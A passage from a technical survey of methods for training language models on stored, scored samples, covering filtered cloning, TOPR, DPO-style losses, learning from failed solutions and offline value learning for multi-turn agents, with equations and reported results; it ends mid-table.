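One method draws $N$ responses to each prompt and clones the likeliest. The other optimises a KL-penalised objective with a relative of DPO. It takes two stored responses to each prompt and trains the policy so that $\beta$ times the difference in their log-ratios matches the difference in their rewards. Each method succeeds if the model it trains gives the top response a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts.

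The coverage coefficient is now an average over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the best response to $x$. A few hard prompts can dominate this average. If the best response has probability 50% on 99 prompts and 0.01% on one, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 102.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a total sample count roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. Best-of-$N$ cloning achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\delta$, if the model can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. It needs about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ samples per prompt, because the best response has probability below $\epsilon/C_{\text{cov}}$ for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. Adaptive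 sampling reduces the total to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ by drawing extra samples only where needed.

The offline reinforcement learning method has the same dependence on $\epsilon$ but needs more assumptions. Coverage has to hold for every policy the model could represent, and the best response has to be more likely than the runner-up by a fixed margin. If the two are almost tied, the policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while still choosing the runner-up. Best-of-$N$ picks the best response whenever both appear in the batch, however close they are. In this setting, using the numerical rewards in an offline loss still requires coverage, and it adds a difficulty with near-ties that best-of-$N$ selection avoids.

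These results apply only partly when the reward comes from an outside scorer. The lower bound still holds, since the model's own likelihood is one possible reward. But coverage is more favourable when the reward is that likelihood, because the target is then the model's most likely response. In the toy case, that response is A, with a coefficient of 2, while the scorer rates D highest, with a coefficient of 20. A sharpened model would learn to give A every time, which is the response the scorer rates worst.

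Huang and colleagues tested the cloning method in experiments but analysed the reinforcement learning method only in theory. They drew 50 responses per prompt and trained the model on the most likely one. Compared with the original model's greedy output, accuracy rose by a relative 19.2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, but by only 1.8% on GSM8K. The gain for Mistral-7B on MATH was 8.9%, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. When the researchers used best-of-$N$ selection without training, most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples lowered accuracy, because the most likely responses were too short to contain proper reasoning.

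In theory, reinforcement learning has a clear advantage once it can explore. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, an online variant of DPO with a bonus for trying uncertain responses. The number of samples XPO needs depends on how well the policy class generalises from one response to another, and no longer on $C_{\text{cov}}$. In one example, the log-probability of a response is a linear function of $d$ known features, up to a normalising constant. Best-of-$N$ cloning can then need exponentially many samples in $d$, because the best response is so rare, whereas XPO needs polynomially many. XPO learns the features' weights from ordinary responses and uses them to find a response that the base model would almost never give. However, the example assumes a far simpler structure than a transformer has, and XPO has to draw new samples while it trains.

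## Learning from low-reward samples

With a threshold of 0.7 in the toy case, filtered cloning discards 80% of the samples, and for a hard prompt it can discard all of them. The developer has already generated and scored these responses, and they contain useful information. A wrong solution shows which mistakes the model currently makes, and it may include several sound steps before the error.

Cloning makes failures rarer because probabilities sum to one, so any probability the passing responses gain must come from other responses. But the loss does not specify which ones. Training directly on failures could lower the probability of the model's most common mistakes. Reversing the sign of the cloning loss on failures is the obvious way to do this, but it eventually ruins the model when used with stored data.

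### Why the negative term has no limit

Suppose a passing response has a reward of 1 and a failing one a reward of −1. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. Applied to stored responses without any correction, it maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum can never exceed zero, but the second part has no upper limit. Each stored copy of a failure contributes $-\log \pi$, which is 2.3 when the failure's probability is 0.1 and 13.8 when it is 0.000001. Every further tenfold reduction in the probability adds another 2.3.

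The expected reward, by contrast, barely changes once a failing response is already unlikely. Moving a probability of 0.1 from a failing response to a passing one raises the expected reward by 0.2, but once the failure's probability is down to 0.000001, removing it adds at most 0.000002. Training still keeps lowering that probability. If each response had its own logit, the downward push on a failure's logit would be proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the failure's probability, so it would be strongest when the failure had almost disappeared. These useless updates also change weights that the model needs for every other response.

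Learning from fresh samples avoids the problem. If the current policy produces a failure with probability $\pi$, each new sample is that failure with probability $\pi$, so the average push on its logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which shrinks as the failure becomes rare. With a stored dataset, the same failure keeps appearing in training however unlikely the current policy is to produce it.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports this process in GRPO when the method's clipping is relaxed and old samples are reused for many updates. Before training collapses, tokens from low-scoring responses become far less likely under the current policy than under the policy that generated them. Tight clipping prevents the collapse but also discards much of the useful signal in the old samples.

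### Tapering the failures

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues designed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) to learn from stored failures without this collapse. TOPR applies the full cloning update to passing responses. For failures, it multiplies the update by the importance ratio $\pi/\mu$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \mu\, R\, \nabla\log\pi \;+\; \sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \mu \left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right]_0^1 R\, \nabla\log\pi$$

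If a failure had probability $\mu = 0.1$ when the model wrote it, its weight $\pi/\mu$ starts at 1. The weight falls to 0.5 when the failure's current probability $\pi$ reaches 0.05, and to 0.01 when $\pi$ reaches 0.001. When the ratio is below 1, each stored copy contributes $-\pi/\mu$ to the objective, so reducing $\pi$ to zero can raise the objective by at most 1 per copy.

Once the ratio $\pi/\mu$ is below 1, $\mu$ cancels and the average update from a failed sample becomes $-\nabla\pi$, the same as with samples drawn from the current policy.

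Passing responses are deliberately treated differently, and the cloning update gives them full weight. If the policy has made a good response unlikely, an importance ratio would give it a tiny weight, and the model would recover slowly.

Several older methods fit the same formula with different clipping limits on the ratio:

| Method | Limits for passing responses | Limits for failures | Uses failures | Bounded objective | Low variance | Fast learning |
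|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (SFT) | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full importance sampling | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that putting any lower limit above zero on the ratio of new to old probability for failures makes the objective unbounded again. PPO instead avoids the problem by stopping the update once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1. With the usual distance of 0.2, if a failure starts at a probability of 0.10, reducing it below 0.08 does not improve the objective any further.

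The taper is a drawback for long responses because the ratio covers the whole response. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the weight on a failed response drops to about 5% of its original value. TOPR may therefore stop learning from a long failed response before it has changed the step that caused the failure.

### A baseline that changes the objective

Reinforcement learning methods often subtract a constant baseline $c$ from the reward. With fresh samples, this reduces noise without changing the average update, but with stored samples it changes what the model learns, as a constant error in the critic does in offline actor-critic.

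In TOPR, the baseline changes the balance between successes and failures. With rewards of 1 and −1, passing responses have a weight of $1-c$ and failures a weight of $1+c$. If a share $p$ of the dataset passes, the effective share of passing responses is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

If correct responses earn a reward of +1 and failures earn −1, subtracting a baseline of −1 gives the failures zero weight, which leaves filtered cloning. In a dataset where half the responses are correct, a baseline of 0.8 reduces the correct responses' share of the total absolute weight to 10%.

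Le Roux and colleagues varied this share using two datasets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one with 10% correct solutions and the other with 50%. In both cases accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20% and dropped markedly above 50%. The best range was similar on MATH. The conventional baseline, the mean reward $2p - 1$, gives an effective share of exactly 50% for any dataset, which is well above the best range in these experiments. Setting the share by selecting samples worked slightly better than setting it with a baseline.

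### What TOPR gained on maths problems

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own solutions, using 16 per problem for GSM8K and 32 for MATH. They used no KL penalty, and each run passed through its stored data once. Naive REINFORCE improved at first but then collapsed, and most of its final outputs were degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better but remained well below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

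Training on only the correct solutions was stable but much less accurate than TOPR. The comparison somewhat favours TOPR, because about a third of the default data were failures, so removing them also meant fewer training steps. However, TOPR also learned faster than correct-only training over several sampling rounds with batches of 50,000 examples.

The choice of examples also affected accuracy. One variant drew 64 solutions to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen incorrect ones. It reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarcer and each one was more valuable.

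TOPR also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check MATH solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of its verdicts that a program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to about 72%, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

The evidence for TOPR's exact clipping rule is weaker than the evidence for training on failures. In the default setting, full importance sampling performed as well as TOPR. It harmed the model only when Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened the limit on gradient size. Invalid solutions then made up 31% of the model's output, up from 12% before training. Truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR, but it did worse when correct solutions were scarce.

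### Regressing the log-ratio onto the reward

Another approach gives every response a finite target. The KL-penalised optimum $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = R(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model and squaring the difference between the two sides gives a regression loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(R(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

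In the toy case at a temperature of 0.2, $V$ is 0.61 and response A scores 0.2. A's target log-ratio is about −2.0, so training lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.07. If the probability falls below 0.07, the squared error pushes it back up. The responses can come from any source because the equation holds for each one separately.

$V(x)$ is hard to compute because it depends on all possible responses to the prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to predict it. They call the method Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) and prove that the joint loss has a unique minimum at the correct policy and value, provided that the data and the reference model cover the same responses. Unlike an ordinary baseline, $V$ affects which policy minimises the loss. If it were zero in the toy case,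 the loss would require all four responses to become more likely, which is impossible.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models, using another language model as the judge. DRO beat KTO, a method for thumbs-up or thumbs-down data, in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Sharing one network between policy and value reduced the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. They did not compare DRO with filtered cloning, so these results do not show whether regression makes better use of scored samples.

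Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, remove the second network by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. For a continuous reward, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The normaliser is then a simple integral:

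$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the target policy makes a response at the top of the range 10 times more likely, a median response about 15 times less likely, and one at the bottom about 2,200 times less likely. Estimating $Z$ from raw scores would be infeasible because very rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed rewards, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take around $10^{40}$ samples.

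The quantile still has to be estimated, but this is much easier. One to three reference samples per prompt were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, but adding samples kept improving the result when the responses came from the reference model.

Quantiles also discard the absolute level of reward, so the best response to a prompt has a quantile near 1 even when all the responses are poor. ReST's percentile filter has the same limitation.

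On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, cloning correct solutions lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO raised it to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%. For chat, the effect of cloning depended on the data. Cloning the preferred responses in UltraFeedback lowered the same model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.1% to 9.8%, but cloning those in Magpie-Air, which came from a stronger model, raised it to 23.0%. QRPO reached about 50% with both datasets. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead over the preference methods to its use of absolute scores, but the lead nearly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

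### Pairs of scored responses

DPO removes $V(x)$ by subtraction. If two responses answer the same prompt, $V(x)$ is the same for both, so the difference in their rewards depends only on the difference in their log-ratios. As Lanchantin and colleagues set out, the Bradley–Terry model turns that difference into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Maximising this probability for the better response $y^+$ over the worse response $y^-$ gives

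$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A fixed scorer can supply the pairs, for example by matching the best of six responses with the worst. The loss then uses the order of the two scores but not the distance between them. D beats C in the toy case just as completely as it beats A. For the pair D and C, the loss pushes C down, although the KL-penalised optimum at a temperature of 0.2 would raise C from 0.15 to 0.40.

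Because only the difference matters, the preferred response can lose probability while the loss improves. Suppose both responses start at 0.10, and training moves the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, but the pair has lost 0.149 of probability to other responses, which may be unscored.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless when the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, but catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance when they mean the opposite. The catastrophic form occurred even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that the probabilities of both responses fell sharply on training and test data. It attributes much of the effect to the similarity of the two responses, because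 an update that makes one less likely then does the same to the other.

DPO is less dangerous than naive REINFORCE because its loss cannot fall below zero and it gives a pair's gradient less weight as the gap between the two responses widens. The gap is the difference between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. But if the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. The weight also shrinks slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 40% of its initial value when the gap reaches 13.8 nats.

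### How much are failures worth?

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how much extra training data incorrect solutions are worth. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models to clone GPT-4 and Gemini solutions to new maths problems. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the cloned model and trained on up to four correct ones. This filtered cloning performed as well as cloning twice as much data from GPT-4 and Gemini.

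Adding failed solutions raised the gain to the equivalent of eight times the data, but only when the pairs were carefully built. For each failed solution, Setlur and colleagues sampled new endings from every step to find where the model could no longer recover. They then ran DPO on pairs that matched a correct solution with the failed one cut off at that step. Ordinary DPO on whole correct and incorrect solutions gave no improvement over cloning the larger models' solutions. Training on whole-solution pairs lowers the probability of the sound steps in the failed solution along with the mistake.

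The eightfold figure includes the problems and solutions supplied by the larger models, but not the compute used to sample the extra completions. The experiments used eight failed solutions per problem and judged each step by the best of five completions. With ten steps per solution, that is 400 extra completions per problem. The gain therefore comes from both the failed solutions and a large amount of new information about where they went wrong.

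The same experiments revealed a weakness of filtered cloning. A solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and a filter that checks only the answer keeps it. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on many more correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. Training on correct solutions with bad steps inserted made the model worse than the one that had generated the solutions.

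Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared learning from successes and failures in online training in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. In each iteration, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model answered MATH problems eight times each, and they updated it on only the correct answers, only the incorrect ones, or both. The figures are the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer.

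| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO with one attempt and kept the variety that correct-only training lost. (The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to a few problems out of 30.)

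The probabilities of success and failure add up to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. With unlimited fresh samples, reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones would therefore give identical updates, but they differ when there are only eight samples. As in RAFT, an update on a correct answer also takes probability from correct answers outside the sample. An update against a wrong answer spreads the freed probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. That helps if the model's alternatives are good, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen.

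Their best weighting is also close to TOPR's. If 63% of answers are correct and each counts one-tenth as much as a failure, correct answers make up about 15% of the total weight.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reach a similar result by maximum likelihood. Their negative-aware fine-tuning treats the old policy as a mixture of a distribution over correct answers and one over incorrect answers. If $r$ is the old policy's success rate on a prompt, a model $\pi_\theta$ of the correct answers implies a model of the incorrect ones:

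$$\pi^-_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - r\,\pi_\theta}{1-r}$$

Training fits $\pi_\theta$ to the correct answers and $\pi^-_\theta$ to the incorrect ones. The negative term is limited here too, since at a success rate of one half, reducing a failure's probability to zero improves the loss by only 0.69. A new problem is that the formula breaks down if a failure becomes too likely, so the method clips it.

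Chen and colleagues report that with fresh samples this method improved significantly on filtered cloning and matched or beat GRPO on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also prove that its updates are identical to GRPO's when the samples come exactly from the current policy. They conclude that most of the gap between cloning and online reinforcement learning came from ignoring failures. That conclusion may be too strong, since RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO without training on failures.

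Which failures to use is still an open question. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, citing earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that a failure is most useful when the comparison isolates one bad step.

Even online training can collapse when it penalises failures. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) stabilises training by skipping updates on responses that the model already finds very likely, whether they succeed or fail. Skipping only the successful ones did not prevent collapse. The proposed explanation is that penalising a whole response also lowers the probability of correct tokens that the model was rightly confident about.

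*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) instead attributes collapse with old samples to noisy updates, in which a few responses with large importance weights dominate the batch. Both causes could operate together. TOPR caps a failure's weight at 1, which guards only against the noise. A failure that is still as likely as when the model wrote it keeps its full weight, so training still lowers the probability of its correct tokens along with that of the mistake.

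### When the filter is safer

Filtered cloning remains the safer choice when the developer doesn't know the probabilities with which the stored responses were generated. Human texts and samples from closed models come without these probabilities, so the developer can't calculate TOPR's ratio. DRO and QRPO don't need them, but their targets still provide little information about responses very different from those in the data.

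Mislabelled responses are another reason for caution. If a checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, filtered cloning loses one training example, whereas a loss with a negative term trains the model to avoid the correct answer.

The filter also suits long training on a small stored dataset, where the harm from a negative term has the most time to build up. It suits prompts on which every sample failed, too. Lowering the probability of every sampled answer to such a prompt doesn't show the model what to write instead, which is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' explanation of why Reinforce trailed GRPO.

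Using failures is most justified when the model wrote them recently, the probabilities it gave them were recorded, and correct answers to the same prompts are available but scarce. Even then, a developer should track both the average reward and how far the probabilities of the stored failures have fallen. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* found that these probabilities fell steeply before collapse, so a steep fall is a good point to stop and draw new samples.

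## Tasks with many turns and uncertain outcomes

In most of the experiments so far, the model finished its response before anything reacted to it. An agent that holds a conversation, shops on a website or operates a phone acts many times and doesn't control what comes back after each action. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) expresses this as a small change to the token-level decision process. When the model ends its turn, the environment appends text, such as the other speaker's answer, before the model continues.

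With that change, the task no longer forms the deterministic tree that Zeng and colleagues describe. The same click may open a product page one day and a pop-up the next. Two shoppers may also reach the same checkout page through different searches, and the right next click is then the same for both. If an agent makes 29 good moves and fails on the thirtieth, a filter discards the good moves too.

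Whether two histories count as the same state depends on how the developer represents them. Full transcripts are almost never identical. *DigiRL* (2024), a method for training agents to control Android phones, uses only the last two screenshots as the state, so different histories count as the same state whenever they end with the same two screenshots.

### When a high score comes from luck

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and a safe move, which always gives 0.6. The stored data contain 500 episodes of each. About 50 of the gambles succeeded, and the average reward across all episodes is 0.35.

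A filter that keeps rewards above 0.9 leaves only the 50 winning gambles. The cloned model therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, less than the policy that produced the data. A value estimate averages over all 500 gambles, including the 450 losses, so it gives the safe move a higher value. This failure of cloning cannot happen with single responses and a fixed scorer.

| Method | Chance of the safe move | Mean reward |
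|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | 0.35 |
| Filter above 0.9 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Filter above 0.5 | 91% | 0.55 |
| Exponential weights on observed rewards, temperature 0.2 | 56% | 0.38 |
| Exponential weights on observed rewards, temperature 0.1 | 15% | 0.18 |
| Exponential weights on estimated action values, temperature 0.2 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Highest estimated action value | 100% | 0.60 |

Weighting by the observed reward gets worse as the temperature falls, because a single payoff of 1 eventually outweighs nine payoffs of 0. Subtracting the state's value, as advantage-weighted regression does, makes no difference because it cancels between the two moves. The weights have to use an estimate of the action's value instead. Return conditioning fails in the same way as the strict filter, because conditioning on a reward of 1 always produces the gamble.

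Pass/fail rewards make the problem milder. In Qin and Springenberg's two-lever example, if the gamble passed 10% of the time and the safe move 60%, the cloned model would choose the safe move 86% of the time.

Value estimation is easier in the example than in a long conversation, because each move in the example has 500 recorded outcomes. In a long conversation most states occur only once, so a risky move that happened to succeed looks better than the safe move. A value network can correct for this only if it generalises from similar states in which the risky move failed.

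### Combining parts of different episodes

Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, argues for value learning with an example from technical support. Some support staff are good with irritated customers, while others are better at solving technical problems. Imitating the most successful conversations copies each person in the situations they handled best. A value-based method could also learn from a friendly employee who calmed a customer and then gave a wrong answer. If other conversations show that calm customers stay patient through a long repair, the method can credit the friendly opening and follow it with the technical expert's solution.

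Suppose the friendly employee calms 90% of angry customers but solves the problem for only 20% of those who calm down, while the technical expert calms 20% and then solves the problem for 80% of them. If customers who stay angry hang up, the friendly employee succeeds 18% of the time and the expert 16%. The friendly opening followed by the expert's solution would succeed 72% of the time.

Filtered cloning gets part of this gain if the cloned model's second step depends only on the customer's mood. Given equal numbers of conversations from both employees, this version would succeed 28% of the time. A version that used the transcript to continue in the style of whichever employee it had first imitated would succeed only 17% of the time. Sampling new conversations from the first version and filtering again would raise its success rate to 52%, and another round would raise it to 66%. Repeated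 filtered cloning can therefore approach the same solution as value learning, but it needs new customers for each round.

Levine argues that pretrained language models help here because predicting what people will type already requires some representation of moods and intentions. He also lists unsolved problems: much of the state of a conversation is in the speakers' heads, and it is unclear how much pretraining reduces the data that reinforcement learning needs. His own group's experiments used tens of thousands of interactions, while some real tasks have only a handful of recorded dialogues.

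### A critic for whole turns

*LMRL Gym* (2023) provides a common test bed of multi-turn language tasks and a toolkit of offline value-based and policy-based methods. The tasks include text-based chess, Wordle and Twenty Questions. In Twenty Questions, the agent tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions, and it loses a point for each question that isn't a correct guess, down to a minimum score of −20. A small language model usually gives the answers, which makes tests easy to run and repeat but misses much of the unpredictability of people.

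Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) note in *ArCHer* that filtered cloning had often matched or beaten reinforcement learning on tasks like these. They treat beating filtered cloning as a sign that the reinforcement learning part of a method works.

One obstacle is that long interactions slow token-level value learning. On one task, ILQL took more than ten days to converge, whereas filtered cloning took less than one day. Treating each complete turn as a single action shortens the sequence of actions, but leaves far too many possible turns to compare.

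ArCHer, short for "Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure", combines the two levels. Its critic evaluates whole turns, and its policy still writes one token at a time. For a conversation so far $s$, a complete turn $u$ and the conversation $s'$ after the reply, the critic minimises

$$\big(Q(s, u) - r - \gamma \bar{V}(s')\big)^2 \;+\; \big(V(s) - \bar{Q}(s, u')\big)^2, \qquad u' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

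where the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term carries rewards backwards one turn at a time, averaging over the replies in the data. The second makes $V(s)$ the average value of the turns that the current policy would write. The policy then writes new turns for the stored conversations, and the critic gives each turn an advantage, $Q - V$, which serves as a single reward at its end. This step needs no replies from the environment, because the critic takes the place that a reward model has in single-response training.

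Zhou and colleagues also prove that the worst-case bound on the error in the advantage estimates is smaller by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ for whole turns of up to $L$ tokens. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

With a fixed dataset, the policy update can favour turns that the critic overrates. The offline version therefore learns $V$ with implicit Q-learning's expectile loss and trains the policy by advantage-weighted regression on the stored turns. Zhou and colleagues compared several versions on Twenty Questions with 157 possible words.

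| Offline method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cloning | −16.8 |
| Filtered cloning | −15.4 |
| ArCHer, expectile values and weighted regression | −14.1 |
| ArCHer, average values and weighted regression | −14.5 |
| ArCHer, policy gradient plus a cloning loss | −15.3 |
| ArCHer, policy gradient alone | −20 |

The best version needed 1.3 fewer questions per game than filtered cloning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to the optimistic expectile values, but average values gave 0.9 of the 1.3. Averaging over luck may explain more of the gain than optimism does. A player who guesses early and is right by luck gets one of the highest returns in the data, so filtering games by total return keeps the reckless guess. A critic that evaluates individual turns also learns from the games in which such guesses failed.

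These results come from one game and a GPT-2 policy, and Zhou and colleagues describe the offline study as preliminary.

### Values inside the next-token probabilities

ArCHer's critic has the usual untrained output layers. Hong and colleagues argue that such layers waste part of what the language model learned in pretraining, so their method, Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning (Q-SFT), stores the values in the ordinary next-token probabilities instead.

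It first clones all the data to estimate the behaviour policy $\mu$. A second copy of the pretrained model, $p_\theta$, then learns from a weighted form of the cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{a' \ne a} \log p_\theta(a' \mid s)\Big], \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\mu(a' \mid s')}$$

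The weight $w$ is a Bellman target that lies between 0 and 1 if developers scale the total reward to that range. A stored token gets a share $w$ of the training target, and the remaining $1 - w$ is spread over the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal{A}$. After training, the token's probability is about $\mu$ times its value, so dividing this probability by $\mu$ recovers the value.

In the gambling example, $\mu$ is 0.5 for both moves. The safe move always has a weight of 0.6, so its learned probability is 0.30. The gamble has a weight of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its learned probability is 0.05. Dividing both probabilities by 0.5 gives the correct values, 0.6 and 0.1.

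At test time the method samples in proportion to $\mu(a \mid s)\, e^{p_\theta(a \mid s)/\beta}$. The rule does not divide $p_\theta$ by $\mu$, so it gives even excellent actions little boost if they are rare. In the four-response example from earlier sections, the learned probabilities for A, B, C and D would be about 0.10, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.05, so the rule would boost B the most and D, the best response, the least. Hong and colleagues prove that $p_\theta$ does not overestimate values that are large enough to matter, but this conservatism puts good, uncommon actions at a disadvantage.

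They compared Q-SFT with ILQL and with cloning of the whole dataset. The ALFWorld figures are unweighted averages over six types of household task.

| Task | Stored data | Cloning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (return) | 625,000 games | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle (return) | 20,000 games | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions (return) | 100,000 conversations | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
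| ALFWorld (success) | 10,000 attempts | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop that scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request. On 100 new requests, Q-SFT averaged 0.63, an offline version of ArCHer 0.57, and cloning 0.55. The training data came from a prompted GPT-3.5 agent's attempts at the rest of the roughly 12,000 requests.

None of these comparisons includes filtered cloning, which might have done much better than cloning everything. In ALFWorld, 34% of the stored attempts succeeded, so a filter would have kept about 3,400 good examples. Q-SFT beat the other trained models on ALFWorld and chess but did not match the agents it learned from. Its ALFWorld success rate was below 34%, and its chess score was below the data's average of 0.21.

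The evidence that Q-SFT preserves pretrained knowledge comes from Twenty Questions. With only 10% of the data, its lead over ILQL was large when the base model was a bigger version of GPT-2. (The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so those results say nothing about pretraining.)

### Choosing among actions on a phone

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly compares offline reinforcement learning with filtered cloning on realistic tasks. The agent sees screenshots of an Android phone and responds with taps and typed text. The reward is 1 if a fixed commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, classifies the task as completed, and 0 otherwise.

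In Digi-Q, Bai and colleagues first fine-tune a vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen. They then freeze the model and train a small value network on its features, using the same kind of backup as ArCHer. Without the first step, the features contained too little information about actions, and the value network gave nearly the same value to every action on a given screen. The value network makes up about 1% of the parameters, so training it takes little compute and is more stable.

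A cloned model proposes 16 actions for each stored screen, and the critic ranks them. The policy learns to imitate the top-ranked action if its value exceeds the value of the state. Unlike weighted regression, this method can teach the policy an action that nobody took on that screen, without pushing down the probability of any stored action.

The datasets contained 1,008 attempts at general tasks and 1,296 at web shopping. The table shows success rates on test instructions, in per cent. The three offline results are averages over three runs.

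| Method | General | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Filtered cloning | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2 | 58.0 |
| DigiRL, with new episodes | 74.5 | 57.3 |

Digi-Q scored 16.7 and 14.2 points higher than filtered cloning, far more than the variation between runs. DigiRL, which uses advantage-weighted regression with a value for each state, scored only about 4 points higher than filtered cloning, and its results varied by about that much between runs.

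Changing one component of Digi-Q at a time removed most or all of this lead on web shopping.

| Version of Digi-Q | Success on web shopping |
|---|---|
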